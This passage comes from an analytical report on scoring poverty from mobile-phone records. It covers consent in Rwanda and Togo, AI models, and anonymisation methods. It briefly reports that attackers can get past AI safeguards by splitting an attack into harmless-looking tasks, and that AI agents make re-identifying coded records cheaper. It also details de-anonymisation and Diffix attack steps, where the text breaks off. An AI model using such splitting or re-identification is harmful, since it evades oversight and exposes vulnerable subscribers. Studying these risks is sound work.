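| Jaskari and colleagues | Calls between two people next month | Average error of 3.11 calls | 3.24 calls, four-month average |
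| Polas | Which customers to offer a discount | 1.9% and 7.6% more expected profit on two datasets, no clear difference on three | Tuned decision trees |
| Wang and colleagues | The next place a person visits, out of 100 | 18.5% right | 33.0% right, a rule based on how often and how recently the person had visited each place |

The gains look largest when models are compared with weak alternatives. Huawei's model had more than twice the success rate of its weakest rival, but its five guesses missed the right answer in 95% of cases. On the European call records, the best neural network beat the four-month average by 4%, and the other three did worse than the average. Most people keep calling the same contacts, and 78% of the pairs who were in touch during the first 30 months were still in touch in the last six.

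Polas's result is the best guide to what better models might add to wealth scores, because wealth models, like the customer-loss models Polas tested, learn from a table of features and a limited number of known answers. An earlier study reported that tabular foundation models were decisively better at predicting which customers would leave, but it compared them with decision trees at default settings. When Polas repeated the comparison on the dataset with the largest reported gain, tuning the trees removed about a third of the foundation models' lead.

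Whether a language model or a simple rule predicts movement better can depend on how researchers set up the test. When Wang and colleagues chose the 99 wrong answers from places near the person, the simple rule beat the language model. When they chose popular places across the city, the language model was right 64% of the time and the rule 44%. Kouam and colleagues note that published movement models often reach 80–90% accuracy in cities. Those figures are probably higher because the tests count every time slot, including the many in which a person stays put. The Shenzhen test counted only moves to a new location.

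Some models carry over to new places. *MoveFM-R* (2025) presents a model that predicts where people will go next, and reports an average accuracy gain of more than 10% over rival models. The model also outperformed its rivals in cities where it had little or no training data. That would matter in a country with few records to train on, but estimating what people own is a different task, and wealth models lost most of their accuracy when moved between Rwanda and Afghanistan.

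#### Reuse matters more than accuracy

A wealth model only estimates wealth, so any other task requires a new model. A foundation model makes it easier to add tasks. Gong and colleagues designed theirs so that its owner can adapt it to a new kind of data by retraining only a small part. Shi and colleagues designed Huawei's to predict several things about the same customer, including whether they will leave or switch to a cheaper package.

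An operator with such a model would have a general profile of each subscriber that it could use to answer new questions. This would make function creep easier even if no single prediction became more accurate. The model may also retain details about the people in its training data, as movement models do.

Operators already use AI on customer records, usually in-house. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes an operator's system for finding customers who may leave. The system replaced phone numbers with codes and ran under the operator's own access rules. *African Mobile Operators Move AI From Strategy to Deployment, GSMA Report Finds* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that operators in Africa are using AI for a growing range of internal functions, such as predicting when equipment will fail. Most of those uses need no profile of individual subscribers. For example, *MobiGPT*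 (2025) describes a foundation model that forecasts traffic and signal quality so that an operator can plan its network.

### Why weak signals stay weak

No model can extract information that the records do not contain. If two subscribers have identical phone records but one is twice as rich as the other, every model must give them the same score. The best possible prediction of wealth y from records x is the average wealth of everyone with those records, written E[y | x]. The share of the variation in wealth that a model can explain therefore has a ceiling:

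highest possible share explained = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between people. A more capable model can get closer to this ceiling but cannot raise it.

Nobody knows how accurate predictions from phone metadata can get. The best wealth model in the four-country study, the one for Togo, explained 35% of the variation. Accuracy was still rising with the size of the survey, so there is probably some room for improvement. If a better model raised the correlation in Togo from 0.59 to 0.65, it would explain 42% of the variation, but the typical error for one person would fall only from 0.81 standard deviations to 0.76.

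Evidence from a much richer source supports the same conclusion. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) used official records of people's lives, written out as text, to predict who would move house. A simple logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy of 0.732, where guessing would score 0.5, and the language models scored between 0.715 and 0.734. The best language model did better on a second measure, which reflects how well a model picks out the minority who move, scoring 0.467 compared with 0.409 for the regression.

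Adding data usually raises accuracy more than improving the model does. In the Shenzhen test, a language model was right 5.6% of the time when given only the current day's movements and 18.5% of the time when also given the previous six days. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference. Moving from GPT-5 to the newer GPT-5.5 raised accuracy by two to seven percentage points, depending on the test. An operator that wants to limit what others can infer from its records should therefore focus more on how many days of records it releases than on which model the recipient uses.

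By making it easier to identify the people behind coded phone records, more capable AI can also improve estimates of their wealth. Once an agent has a person's name, it can add facts from the web, such as their employer, their profession or photographs of their house. An estimate that uses those facts could be much better than one based on calls alone, at least for people with a public presence.

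### How large the added risk is

The disagreement is over whether naming people in a given country is hard because the work is slow or because the information does not exist. AI removes the first obstacle but does little about the second. In Switzerland, which has directories, registers and company websites, the main obstacle was labour. In a country where most people appear in no public source, an agent will often find nothing, though a single leaked register could quickly change that.

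AI also adds little for police forces and agencies that can already get names from operators. Running the Swiss method on all 5.83 million numbers in Togo's records would cost about $13 million at $2.24 an attempt, and the operators could produce the results from their own customer files.

Most of the added risk comes from people who hold coded records but can't look up whose they are. Until recently, someone who stole such records also needed the skills to match them with other data. Thees and colleagues expect those skills to matter less and less. They think open-weight models that run on ordinary hardware could already handle much of their matching process. An attacker using such a model would pay no fees to a provider and leave no logs that the provider could use to detect the attack.

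Providers build safeguards into their models, and the Swiss results depend on those in the model the team used. But Li found that an attacker could get around such safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks. No provider monitors how people use open-weight models.

An attacker who keeps a copy of a released file can also try again with each new model and each newly leaked register. Thees and colleagues argue that data holders should stop treating the effort an attack requires as protection. They also say that agents strengthen the case that location data count as personal data under the GDPR's Recital 26, because agents make identifying someone cheaper and faster. An operator that judged its coded records anonymous when identifying one person took a skilled analyst several hours would need to reassess that judgement.

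## What consent covers and whom it leaves out

Informed consent is permission given after learning who will use one's data and for what, with a real chance to refuse. Few of the people whose phone records appear in the studies above gave it. In Rwanda, 856 people let researchers match their survey answers to their phone records, and the researchers estimated the wealth of 1.5 million subscribers, about 1,750 for each person who had agreed. In Togo, 8,915 people agreed and the model scored 5.83 million phone numbers, about 650 for each person who had agreed.

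### Who gave permission, and when

The Rwandan interviewers explained the goals of the study over the phone and asked for spoken permission to match the answers to coded call records. By then, the operator had given Blumenstock and colleagues its log of every call and text from early 2005 to mid-2009. They had used it to find the 800,000 numbers still in regular use and assign each to a district, so that the sample would cover the whole country. The 3% of people who picked up but declined the interview kept their answers out of the training data. The model could still score them, because scoring needed only the call records.

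Novissi, Togo's emergency cash programme, followed the same order. The table combines figures from Aiken and colleagues, who built the phone score, and from the World Bank's *NOVISSI TOGO*, a study of how the programme worked.

| Step in the rural programme | How many | Permission described in the two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Both operators give researchers their records for March to September 2020 | 5.83 million numbers | None from subscribers |
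| Interviewers phone a sample of those numbers | 8,915 usable interviews | Consent to match answers to phone records |
| The model scores every number | 5.83 million numbers | None from subscribers |
| The government receives the numbers that scored below the cut-off | About 750,000 numbers | None from subscribers |
| People register | 519,972 people | Consent to share voter details |
| The programme pays | About 139,000 people | Nothing further |

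The researchers chose whom to interview partly by estimating each subscriber's likely home area, wealth and phone spending. Even the 8,915 people who agreed therefore had their records analysed before anyone called them.

Another group may not have agreed to the use of their phone records. In 2018 and 2019, interviewers for a national household survey asked for a phone number so they could contact the household again. Aiken and colleagues later matched 4,171 of these households to phone records to simulate a national programme. In their account of data privacy, they mention informed consent only for the 2020 phone survey.

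#### What applicants agreed to

Applicants dialled a short code and filled in a form on their phones. According to the World Bank, the form asked them to agree to share their surname, their voter number and a security code printed on the voter card. Phone records are not on that list. The World Bank also describes the consent more loosely, as permission to use personal information for further assessment, and a lawyer might argue that this covers a phone-based score. But the model had scored the phone numbers before registration opened in November 2020, so an applicant who refused would have lost the payment without affecting the score.

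#### What happened to everyone else's records

About nine in ten of the scored phone numbers belonged to people who never registered. The researchers replaced all the numbers with codes before the analysis and kept the records on secure university servers. They had signed confidentiality and data-use agreements with both operators, and the World Bank reports that nobody else, including the government, received the records.

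The government received the shortlist of about 750,000 phone numbers. The list gave no consumption figures, but every number on it belonged to someone the model had placed below $1.25 a day. The programme paid fewer than one in five of them. The state therefore learned that the model had classed some 600,000 other people as poor. They got nothing in return, and neither account describes anyone asking for their consent. The World Bank says strict data-protection rules covered the transfer, and there is no sign that officials misused the list.

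### Why asking each person is difficult

Accepting an operator's terms is a poor basis for assuming that a subscriber agreed to a poverty score, though it is the simplest defence of reusing phone records. MTN (2026) explains in its privacy notice that it may need to collect, use and store personal data to run its business, and that what it collects depends on the services a customer uses. A notice like this informs customers without asking them anything. Operators need CDRs for billing, so anyone who wants a working phone has to accept them for that purpose. Togolese subscribers could not have avoided the score by changing networks, because both of the country's operators supplied records.

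Asking for consent when people apply for aid is not much better. A rural payment of $13 covered about ten days' spending for someone at the $1.25-a-day cut-off, and Novissi offered no other way to apply. People in that position will agree to almost anything on the form. Accepting the money also created new records, because the programme automatically opened a mobile money account for anyone who lacked one. It opened 170,278 accounts between April 2020 and January 2021. Rural Togolese considered mobile money the most sensitive part of phone metadata.

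Many people in Togo could not have read a consent request. In 2019, 67% of Togolese aged 15 or over could read or write, and the World Bank found that many applicants needed help from relatives and friends to complete the aid application form. Those helpers therefore knew who had applied.

Even a well-informed applicant can agree only to uses that somebody has thought of. Officials in Togo compiled a voter register in late 2019 for a presidential election the following February, and by April the government was using it to check Novissi applicants' homes and occupations. Emergency measures made it easier to share the register. Most voters would probably have approved, but none of them could have agreed to this use when they registered. Novissi also kept the details of applicants it turned down, so that it could enrol them automatically if the rules changed. Asking people to accept any future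 use would formally cover such cases, but it would tell them almost nothing about what they were agreeing to.

Consent is also limited because phone records describe at least two people, a problem that better explanations cannot solve. The strongest predictor of a Rwandan respondent's wealth came from the texting habits of that person's contacts, and nobody asked those contacts for consent. To respect one person's refusal fully, an operator would also have to delete that person's calls from everybody else's records.

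### What people in rural Togo wanted to keep private

The interviews in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* are the best evidence of what people scored by such a system think about it. Between January 2021 and April 2023, the researchers spoke to 124 people in Togolese villages and interviewed 32 of them specifically about privacy.

The researchers needed three attempts to find questions that worked. They first phoned 16 people and asked how they would feel if various organisations saw their phone metadata. Many could not answer because they did not know what operators record. Some thought the records included what people said on calls, and others were confused about how precisely the records showed location. The researchers then made laminated picture cards for mobile money, calls, texts and location, and tried them with 20 people in two villages. The cards explained the data well,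 but many people still could not imagine what anyone would do with it, good or bad. An applicant may therefore understand what an operator records without knowing that the data can reveal poverty.

In the main interviews, held in three villages in 2023, the researchers began by asking people about their own lives and what they would not want others to know. Most talked about money. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 talked about shame, nine about jealousy and six about loss of autonomy. One woman who could not feed her family for three days told only her brother-in-law, because her relatives might have told her to leave her husband. Others hid good fortune, fearing that envious neighbours would use witchcraft against them. Several women hid their earnings from their husbands, who might spend the money, and some men hid savings from their wives.

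People were much less worried about the state than about people they knew. Of the 15 who discussed phone metadata, 11 were concerned mainly about spouses, relatives and neighbours. One man did not mind the government seeing his mobile money transfers because it "can't envy me". Several hoped that officials who knew how poor they were would help.

The researchers also read four invented stories to 13 people. In two, the government used phone records to give money to the poor or to time public announcements around religious services. In the others, it used them to force poor people to work or to punish people who did not practise a religion. All 13 rejected the harmful uses and accepted the helpful ones, provided the inferences were accurate. Ten pointed out ways the inferences might be wrong. One woman noted that the money in a person's mobile money account may belong to somebody else.

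#### How far the interviews can be trusted

The sample was only 32 people from three villages chosen for variety, and none had gone beyond middle school. Village development committees helped to recruit them, and many chose to talk in public places. Participants often assumed at first that the researchers worked for Novissi, and 15 had received its payments. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain why people talked so much about money and saw the government as a source of help. Participants may also have been reluctant to criticise the state in front of neighbours, to someone they thought might control their next payment. The researchers offered everyone an off-the-record conversation, and nobody accepted.

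The researchers did not prompt people with a list of worries, so someone who never mentioned surveillance may still have feared it. One 60-year-old man raised it himself, saying that a person with a phone "has nowhere to hide".

Scholars of privacy and development mostly share his worry. They warn that governments can use records collected for aid to find dissidents or stop migrants. The interviews could not test this fear properly, because listeners learned from each story what the government intended. In practice, function creep comes later, and villagers have little way of seeing it happen.

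Both groups may be right about the dangers they know best, but the villagers' fears reveal a risk that experts can miss. Novissi sent texts inviting people on the shortlist to apply, and 22% of the SIM cards in its registration data were shared. A husband or cousin who picked up the phone could have learned that the owner might qualify for a programme for the poor. Notices and consent requests could expose people in the same way.

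### Asking by text message

*Informed Consent* (Mazer, Carta and Kaffenberger, 2014) reports the closest thing to a test of consent for phone-based scoring. The study took place in Tanzania with First Access, a company that used phone records to assess loan applicants and employed one of the three researchers. After 24 interviews, they ran eight focus groups with 64 people in Dar es Salaam and Mwanza. Participants received texts on their own phones as though they had just applied for a loan. The main text asked whether they authorised the use of their phone records in the application, and they could reply 1 to agree, 2 for more information or 3 to refuse. Follow-up texts of at most 160 characters each explained what the records contain and promised confidentiality.

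Mazer and colleagues found that simple messages could give people a basic understanding, but one message might not be enough. When they described the request in interviews, most people agreed or asked for more information. Several worried that the company could read their texts or listen to their calls, and some feared that fraudsters would send fake requests. Many said that needing a loan would outweigh any privacy concern, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were comfortable with the scoring.

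One text promised that First Access never shared personal information with anyone, yet it also said that the company made loan recommendations to lenders. A recommendation is a judgement about the applicant, and probably the one that matters most to them. Some participants kept their savings on a second SIM card, stored outside the phone, to protect the money from scams. Mazer and colleagues suggested explaining to these customers the value of sharing all their numbers, to make the score more accurate. Sharing the second number would have opened the account they had taken the most trouble to protect to the lender.

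The study had no comparison group and no real loans, and it did not measure how many people understood each message. *Remote consent approaches for mobile phone surveys of non communicable disease risk* (2022) used a stronger design, randomly assigning people in Colombia and Uganda to one of five ways of giving consent. But that trial concerned automated health surveys, and agreeing to answer questions is much easier to understand than agreeing to the reuse of existing records.

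CJID's *Who Gave Them My Number?* explains that any subscriber in Nigeria can text STOP to 2442 to block unsolicited commercial calls and messages, and can opt back in to particular sectors such as banking. It argues that the laws meant to prevent such messages in Nigeria and Ghana keep failing. Opting out also does not stop an operator from analysing the subscriber's records.

No published trial appears to have had an operator text its subscribers about the reuse of their records and count how many objected. Cost does not explain this gap, since at the standard Togolese price of about $0.06 a text, a message to all 5.83 million numbers would have cost roughly $350,000, or 3.5% of the $10 million that the World Bank says the rural programme spent. An operator's own cost would be lower. For people who cannot read, Novissi already had a radio campaign on about 30 stations in seven languages,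 which could have explained the use of phone records as well as the payments.

### Alternatives to individual consent

Under an opt-out, the analysis goes ahead but leaves out anyone who objects. The World Bank recommended considering both opt-in and opt-out mechanisms for programmes that follow Novissi. An opt-out keeps most people in the data, which matters to analysts because objectors may differ from everyone else. If 5% of subscribers opted out and they travelled twice as often as other subscribers, a table of trips would lose nearly a tenth of all journeys. Analysts already accept a larger gap, since phone records leave out everyone without a phone and, in many projects, every customer of a rival operator.

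A more serious objection is that not opting out is weak evidence of consent. People who share a phone, cannot read the message or never hear the broadcast stay in the data by default, and they are likely to be the poorest. Opting out of scoring could also cost them money unless the programme offers another way to qualify.

Village meetings can reach people whom a text message cannot, and let them discuss a project before it starts. Supporters of data trusts go further and want a body to manage data and make decisions on a community's behalf. The World Bank calls such trusts a viable option for phone records.

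The Togolese interviews show how local control of data can go wrong. The researchers warn that a village elder, a natural choice for anyone worried about distant corporations, is the kind of person villagers want to keep their data from. They suggest combining local control with strict limits on who in the community can see the data and when access ends. Consulting a village about a project's purpose, its appeals process and the wording of its messages is safer, because it doesn't require showing anyone a neighbour's records. Even then, the people consulted may not represent the interests of a wife who hides her earnings from her husband.

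Some harms, such as a lender's refusal to serve a poor district, fall on people as members of a group. The central concern of *Group Privacy* (2017), a book edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, is that modern analysis sorts people into groups they may not know they belong to, so rights that protect one identified person at a time can miss the harm.

A reasonable objection to group rights is that it is unclear who would exercise them. A village has leaders and meetings, but the 750,000 owners of shortlisted numbers in Togo had only a score in common and could not have found one another. A regulator or ethics board would have to act for them. Before approving a project, it could ask what would happen to a district or an ethnic group if the results became public. If they would cause harm, it could block the results or have them made less detailed.

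An ethics committee can examine risks that subscribers lack the time or training to assess, and set conditions for the research. A committee at the University of California, Berkeley, approved the plan for storing Togo's records and limiting who could see them. Two American universities approved the Rwandan study.

Ethics review works best for the people researchers interview. In both countries, the researchers obtained consent from respondents but scored the other subscribers without their consent. The review committees were in the United States, far from anyone the scores might affect. An operator that builds a credit score for its own customers, or a ministry that reruns the model after the researchers leave, may not need a committee's approval.

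**Public interest.** Governments can also justify using the records without consent on the grounds that the public benefits. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* explains that international law allows states to set aside some aspects of privacy, including informed consent, in a crisis, if the use is necessary for a legitimate legal purpose and proportionate to the task. McDonald, however, argued about Ebola in Liberia that an emergency does not by itself create a legal basis for taking people's records. Agreements to share phone data do not solve this problem for subscribers. For example, the *Redacted Data Analytics Sharing Agreement* from one public health project is between an operator and an intermediary that coordinates and funds the work. It names a government ministry as the end user, but the subscribers are not a party to it.

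Necessity and proportionality are useful tests because they can be applied to each part of a project. Counting trips between districts during an epidemic passes fairly easily, since the ministry needs only totals and could not get consent from millions of people in time. Novissi passes only in part. The World Bank argues that the programme was the only feasible way to respond quickly, because there was no register of poor households and in-person enrolment was unsafe. But the operators granted access because of the pandemic, and the researchers also obtained records from 2018 and 2019, which they used to simulate a national programme and to test how models perform over time. This research was worthwhile, but it was not needed to pay anyone in 2020.

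The programme may not have needed to score the whole country. The cut-off came from the survey respondents' predicted consumption, so the programme could have set it without scoring every subscriber. It could then have asked applicants for permission to use their phone records and scored only those who agreed. Even if all of them had agreed, it would have scored about 520,000 numbers, less than a tenth of the total, and would not have created a list of poor people who had never applied.

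Under this design, the programme could not have sent invitations to the people most likely to qualify, and it might not have been able to pay applicants within minutes of registration. Applicants would still have been under pressure to say yes, and the score would still have drawn on their contacts' calls. The Bangladesh study has already used a version of this design on a smaller scale.

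## Technical limits on what leaves the operator

Operators rarely ask subscribers for consent, so a subscriber's privacy depends heavily on what the operator shares with outsiders. The operator can share records for a sample of its customers with identities replaced by codes, make those records less precise before sharing them, publish only totals, or keep all the data on its own servers and answer outsiders' questions about it. Each option gives outsiders less than the one before and rules out more uses.

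### Coded samples: Orange's challenges in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal

In 2012 the operator Orange invited researchers to compete for access to phone records from Côte d'Ivoire in its Data for Development (D4D) contest. *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (2018) describes this as the first time an operator had opened a large set of such records from an African country to researchers around the world. Orange started with 2.5 billion calls and texts between about five million customers over 150 days. It replaced the phone numbers with codes and released four extracts, which Blondel, Esch and colleagues (2012) describe in *Data for Development*.

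| Extract | People covered | Location | How long a code lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly calls between pairs of antennas | All customers, as totals | Antenna | No codes |
| Detailed movements | 50,000, redrawn every two weeks | Antenna | Two weeks |
| Long-term movements | 500,000 in one passage of the paper, 50,000 in another | One of 255 sub-prefectures | 150 days |
| Contacts | 5,000 customers, their contacts and their contacts' contacts | None | 150 days, with different codes in each customer's network |

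The organisers knew that an attacker could identify a person from a few known places and times, then follow that person through the rest of the records. They therefore offered detailed locations or a long period, but not both. A week of tower records is enough to make most people unique, so this does little to prevent identification, but it limits an attacker to two weeks of someone's movements instead of five months.

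Orange asked two computer scientists to test the contacts extract before releasing it. The extract gave a person who appeared in two customers' networks a different code in each, so that nobody could join the networks into one large map of who knew whom. Sharad and Danezis (2014), in *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique*, describe how they broke the first version. They matched people by how many contacts they and their contacts had, which stayed the same from one network to the next. Someone with three contacts, who themselves had 8, 19 and 25 contacts, had the signature 3, 8, 19, 25 in every network. The researchers published results for two public social networks that they had processed in the same way as Orange's data. Among the direct contacts of the selected customers, they correctly matched everyone who appeared twice and wrongly matched at most 0.04% of pairs of different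 people.

Orange then released fewer networks, deleted the links among contacts' contacts, and removed the number, length and direction of calls. The signatures no longer worked, so Sharad and Danezis trained a model to recognise people from rougher patterns in how many contacts their contacts had. When set to falsely match one in every 1,000 pairs of different people, the model still linked 53% of the direct contacts who appeared twice in one test network, and 16% in the other. Across all kinds of pairs, the figure was about 6% in both.

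At those rates, an attacker could not rebuild the whole map. Someone searching for one person among 1,000 others would get about one false match and have a 6% chance of finding the right one. An attacker who already knew which networks overlapped could discard most of the false matches. Sharad and Danezis treat their success rates as a minimum, because a better method could achieve higher rates with the same data.

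The first contest drew 260 applications and produced more than 80 papers within three months, according to *D4D-Senegal* (de Montjoye, Smoreda and colleagues, 2014), which sets out the rules for a second contest. The second contest used the 2013 records of more than nine million customers of Sonatel, Orange's operator in Senegal. The organisers released no contact networks this time. They moved each tower's recorded location to a random point within the area it served and rounded times down to the nearest ten minutes. They again offered either two weeks of tower-level movements (about 300,000 people at a time) or a year of movements between 123 districts (146,352 people).

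But the organisers weakened privacy by keeping only customers who had used their phones on more than 75% of days. This gave researchers fuller traces, but such customers also leave the most points for an attacker to match. The organisers wrote that coarsening the data makes re-identification only slightly harder. In both contests, much of the protection came from selecting the teams, which in Côte d'Ivoire also had to sign non-disclosure and ethics agreements. This kind of release suits open-ended research by a small number of known teams, but not publication, because people who have signed no agreement have little reason to refrain from identifying customers.

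### Blurring the records

Coarsening means making places or times less precise, for example by giving the district instead of the tower. Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested this on a month of records for 1.4 million people in a large city region of a developing country. They produced versions with different levels of detail and calculated how much of a person's data an attacker would need to know to find the rest. They also asked 32 researchers from the Senegal contest to rate how useful each version would be, from 1 to 10.

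| | Most detailed version | Least detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Areas of about 3 km² | Areas of about 100 km² |
| Time | Hour | Day |
| Points an attacker needs, on average | 2.6 | 32 |
| Share of the person's data that this represents | 7% | 51% |
| Usefulness | 9.3 | 4.0 |

An attacker who needs 32 points about someone probably already knows that person very well, so the coarsest version offers protection against strangers. It offers much less against a husband or an employer, who may know that many points and would still learn the other half.

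Making location data coarser can protect people better with little loss of usefulness. With times rounded to the day, experts rated areas of 36 km² and 100 km² about equally useful, but an attacker needed 29% of a person's data for the smaller areas and 51% for the larger ones. A project that needs only daily data could therefore choose the larger areas. Noriega-Campero and colleagues would share even the coarsest version only with a limited number of teams under signed agreements. They would let outsiders use the most detailed versions only through ready-made indicators or queries run on the operator's own system.

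The ratings are opinions about usefulness. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, instead measured the damage to a particular product, the table of trips between areas. They had 34 days of CDRs for 4.57 million people in Shenzhen. Among people who made or received at least one call a day on average, the two most-used towers singled out 17%, and the top three singled out 49%. The researchers merged neighbouring towers into larger and larger squares, up to 2.8 km across, and recalculated the table each time. They defined the loss as

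loss = Σ |trips before − trips after| / Σ trips before

where the sums run over every pair of areas. If merging towers turned 412 trips from North to Centre into 392, and 35 trips from North to South into 55, the loss would be (20 + 20) / 447, or 9%.

The loss followed the curve loss = c − a·x^b, where x is the share of people who are still unique and a, b and c are positive numbers fitted to the data. An operator could use such a curve to decide how far to merge its towers. But if the recipient wants only the trip table, the operator can release that instead of the traces.

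#### Making every trace match others

Coarsening lowers the share of people whose records are unique, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular person's record will match someone else's. A dataset has k-anonymity if every record is identical to at least k − 1 others, so an attacker who knows any number of points in a person's record always finds at least k candidates.

In the earlier example, three points made each of the six invented subscribers unique. If the operator merges towers 118 and 163 into one area called West, A41F, 5D07 and B96C have the same trace, which is West in the morning, tower 204 at lunchtime and West in the evening. 8E2B and D3F4 match each other because both were in West all day. 19AE, who was at tower 204 in the morning, still matches nobody. To reach k = 2, the operator must delete 19AE or merge the remaining towers, but merging them would leave nothing to study.

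One subscriber whose trace is hard to match with others is a small problem when each person has three points, but real traces have hundreds, and almost everyone's is hard to match in some way. Until recently, methods that produced k-anonymous traces either took too long on large datasets or damaged the data badly. *k-Anonymizing Millions of Trajectories* (2025), due to appear at a 2026 networking conference, presents a method called k-scale that handles about a million traces, about 100 times more than many earlier methods could. In the paper's tests on country-scale datasets, k-scale preserved the data better than rival methods for publishing traces.

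This makes k-anonymity practical for a medium-sized operator, but an attacker can still learn where someone was without identifying his trace. For example, an attacker who knows that a man was in West at lunchtime finds two matching traces, 8E2B and D3F4, and cannot tell which is his. Both traces also show West in the morning and evening, so the attacker learns where he was all day. The guarantee also covers only one release at a time. If an operator publishes two k-anonymous versions of the same records, grouped differently, an attacker who compares them may be able to narrow the candidates to one.

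k-anonymous traces suit transport planning and research that follows people from place to place, where a trip table would leave out the order of the stops. They are a poor choice where the common pattern is itself the secret, such as regular visits to a clinic.

### Totals with the small ones removed

An operator that releases only totals usually deletes the small ones, but there is no agreed minimum. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023) note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use a minimum of 15 for cancer statistics, while California's education department uses 10. They add that deleting small totals offers no provable protection by itself.

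One weakness of withholding small counts is that readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. Suppose a table shows 421 trips out of North and 412 from North to Centre, and leaves the only other entry, North to South, blank because it is below 15. Anyone can work out that the missing entry is 9, so the operator has to delete a second entry or the row total as well. Subtraction also works between tables, if one covers all subscribers and another covers everyone except a small group.

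The more powerful attacks described earlier rebuild people's paths from totals or detect whose records are in those totals. Deleting small counts stopped the detection attack only when it removed nearly all of the data.

Deleting counts below a minimum works better on tables that are already coarse, but officials want figures for small places, which are the ones a minimum removes, so there is pressure to lower it. Flowminder's *Changes to note in our new population mobility dataset* explains that, in Haiti, Flowminder began deciding what to withhold according to how much of the population the data covered, which let it publish figures for more of the country's small communal sections. Such a rule tests whether a figure is reliable, so it would not necessarily hide a reliable figure that describes very few people.

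Monthly totals between districts suit official statistics as well as the epidemic and displacement work described earlier. They cannot be used to study how individuals behave over time or to choose individual recipients of aid.

### Keeping the records and answering questions

If the analysis runs on the operator's own system, no outsider needs a copy of the records. The best-known attempt to make this routine was OPAL (Open Algorithms), which was meant to "send the code to the data". Flowminder's *OPAL programme* lists the founders as MIT, Imperial College London, the operators Orange and Telefónica, the World Economic Forum and Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit that works on data for development. Outsiders would send questions to the system and receive totals. A board of experts and members of the local community would approve the questions in advance, according to The Innovator, a technology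 publication.

OPAL ran pilots in Senegal, with Sonatel and the national statistics office, and in Colombia, with Telefónica and two government bodies. OPAL's *Status Overview* (2018) describes them as "two €1.5M pilots". The French development agency was a main funder. Both pilots were due to finish in mid-2018, according to *Participatory Design of Data-Projects* (2018), a brief from SDSN, a UN-backed research network.

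Work on OPAL continued after the pilots. In early 2020 the founders asked Flowminder to take over OPAL for phone data, and Flowminder began in Haiti with new money from the French agency and an American foundation. Data-Pop Alliance kept the name for other work, including a project to study climate migration with Sonatel's records. In 2023–24 it was still planning to have a first working version of that project by the end of 2024. Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* now presents OPAL as a system for coordinating disaster relief, with a flood pilot in Senegal that uses satellite images and reports from residents. These later accounts give no sign that the statistics offices in Senegal and Colombia kept using the original system.

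#### FlowKit

Flowminder's own software, FlowKit, has been in use for longer. It is open source and runs behind the operator's firewall. The operator follows Flowminder's instructions to replace phone numbers with codes before loading the records, and FlowKit turns the records into counts of people and trips. Flowminder says in a document on its standards that it chose to process all CDRs inside the firewall, despite some disadvantage in computing power, and that it has no access to phone numbers.

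Flowminder could list five places that used FlowKit by the time it announced its plans for OPAL. The table shows the latest public evidence that FlowKit was active in each.

| Country | Where FlowKit was installed | Latest evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Digicel | Report published in November 2026 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Vodacom | Documents for new estimates published in November 2026 |
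| Ghana | Vodafone | Partnership renewed in January 2023 |
| Namibia | MTC | Flowminder's list |
| Mozambique | The telecommunications regulator | Flowminder's list |

Mozambique's arrangement differs from the others because it went through the regulator. According to *FlowKit demo*, a Flowminder presentation (Harrison, 2022), three Mozambican operators worked with Flowminder this way. If the software sits at the regulator, the records have passed from the three operators to a public body, and the firewall protects them only from people outside that body.

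It is also unclear where the servers are in Haiti. Flowminder's *Haiti, we're back* (2026) attributes a gap in the figures to no CDRs reaching "our servers". These may be machines that Flowminder runs inside Digicel, as its standards require. An operator, regulator or funder could settle the question by asking who owns the machine, who can log in to it and what the logs record.

The Haitian system stopped when funding fell short and restarted when new funding arrived. The US government's aid agency was paying for the work in 2023. In *A brief interruption but a lasting commitment to mobility data in Haiti* (2025), Flowminder announced that it could not produce the July 2025 update because of funding shortfalls and expected to resume in August. Monthly figures resumed in March 2026, with 12 months of funding from the Inter-American Development Bank and FAES, a Haitian public fund. The figures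 are missing for June to October 2025, which was most of the hurricane season. Flowminder's *Methodological report* names Gavi as the funder in Congo.

Flowminder had hoped to rely less on donors by giving away OPAL's low-resolution movement figures and charging for figures with more detail in place and time. Charging would have made the system more durable, but it would also have given the supplier a financial reason to release the most revealing totals. A national committee with members from civil society was to oversee the outputs, and it would have needed the power to refuse paying customers.

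Nobody appears to have published an attack on FlowKit. The design stops outsiders from copying the records, which removes the main opportunity for the re-identification attacks described earlier. It does not prevent attacks on the released totals or misuse by the operator. It permits regular statistics and emergency analysis. It could also support a wealth model, because the operator can limit the feature calculations to the one or two thousand people who agreed to answer a survey.

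### The attack on Diffix

Systems like OPAL limit outsiders to approved questions. Analysts would prefer to ask anything they like, and the German company Aircloak sold Diffix, a product meant to make this safe. Diffix sat between the analyst and the database and added a little random noise to every count. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed how to use that noise to learn private facts.

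Noise is a weak defence if an analyst can ask the same question 1,000 times and average the answers. Diffix therefore used "sticky" noise, which stayed the same whenever a question was repeated. Each condition in a question, such as "called from tower 118 on Monday at 9", added two random numbers to the answer, each with a standard deviation of 1. One depended only on the wording of the condition, and the other also depended on which people matched the whole question. A question with three conditions had a typical error of √6, or about 2.4 people. Diffix also gave no answer if only a handful of people matched.

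Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a man called from near a clinic on a certain morning. The attacker knows some facts about him that also fit several other people, and one further fact that, combined with them, fits only him. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Ask how many people fit the shared facts and were not at the clinic.
2. Ask the same question, but leave out anyone who fits the further fact. This always leaves out the target.
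3. Subtract one answer from the other. If the target was at the clinic, he was in neither count, so both questions matched exactly the same people and the noise on their shared conditions cancels out.
4. Repeat with meaningless extra conditions that exclude nobody. If the two groups are the same, the difference between the answers stays constant. If the target is in one group and not the other, the difference jumps about.

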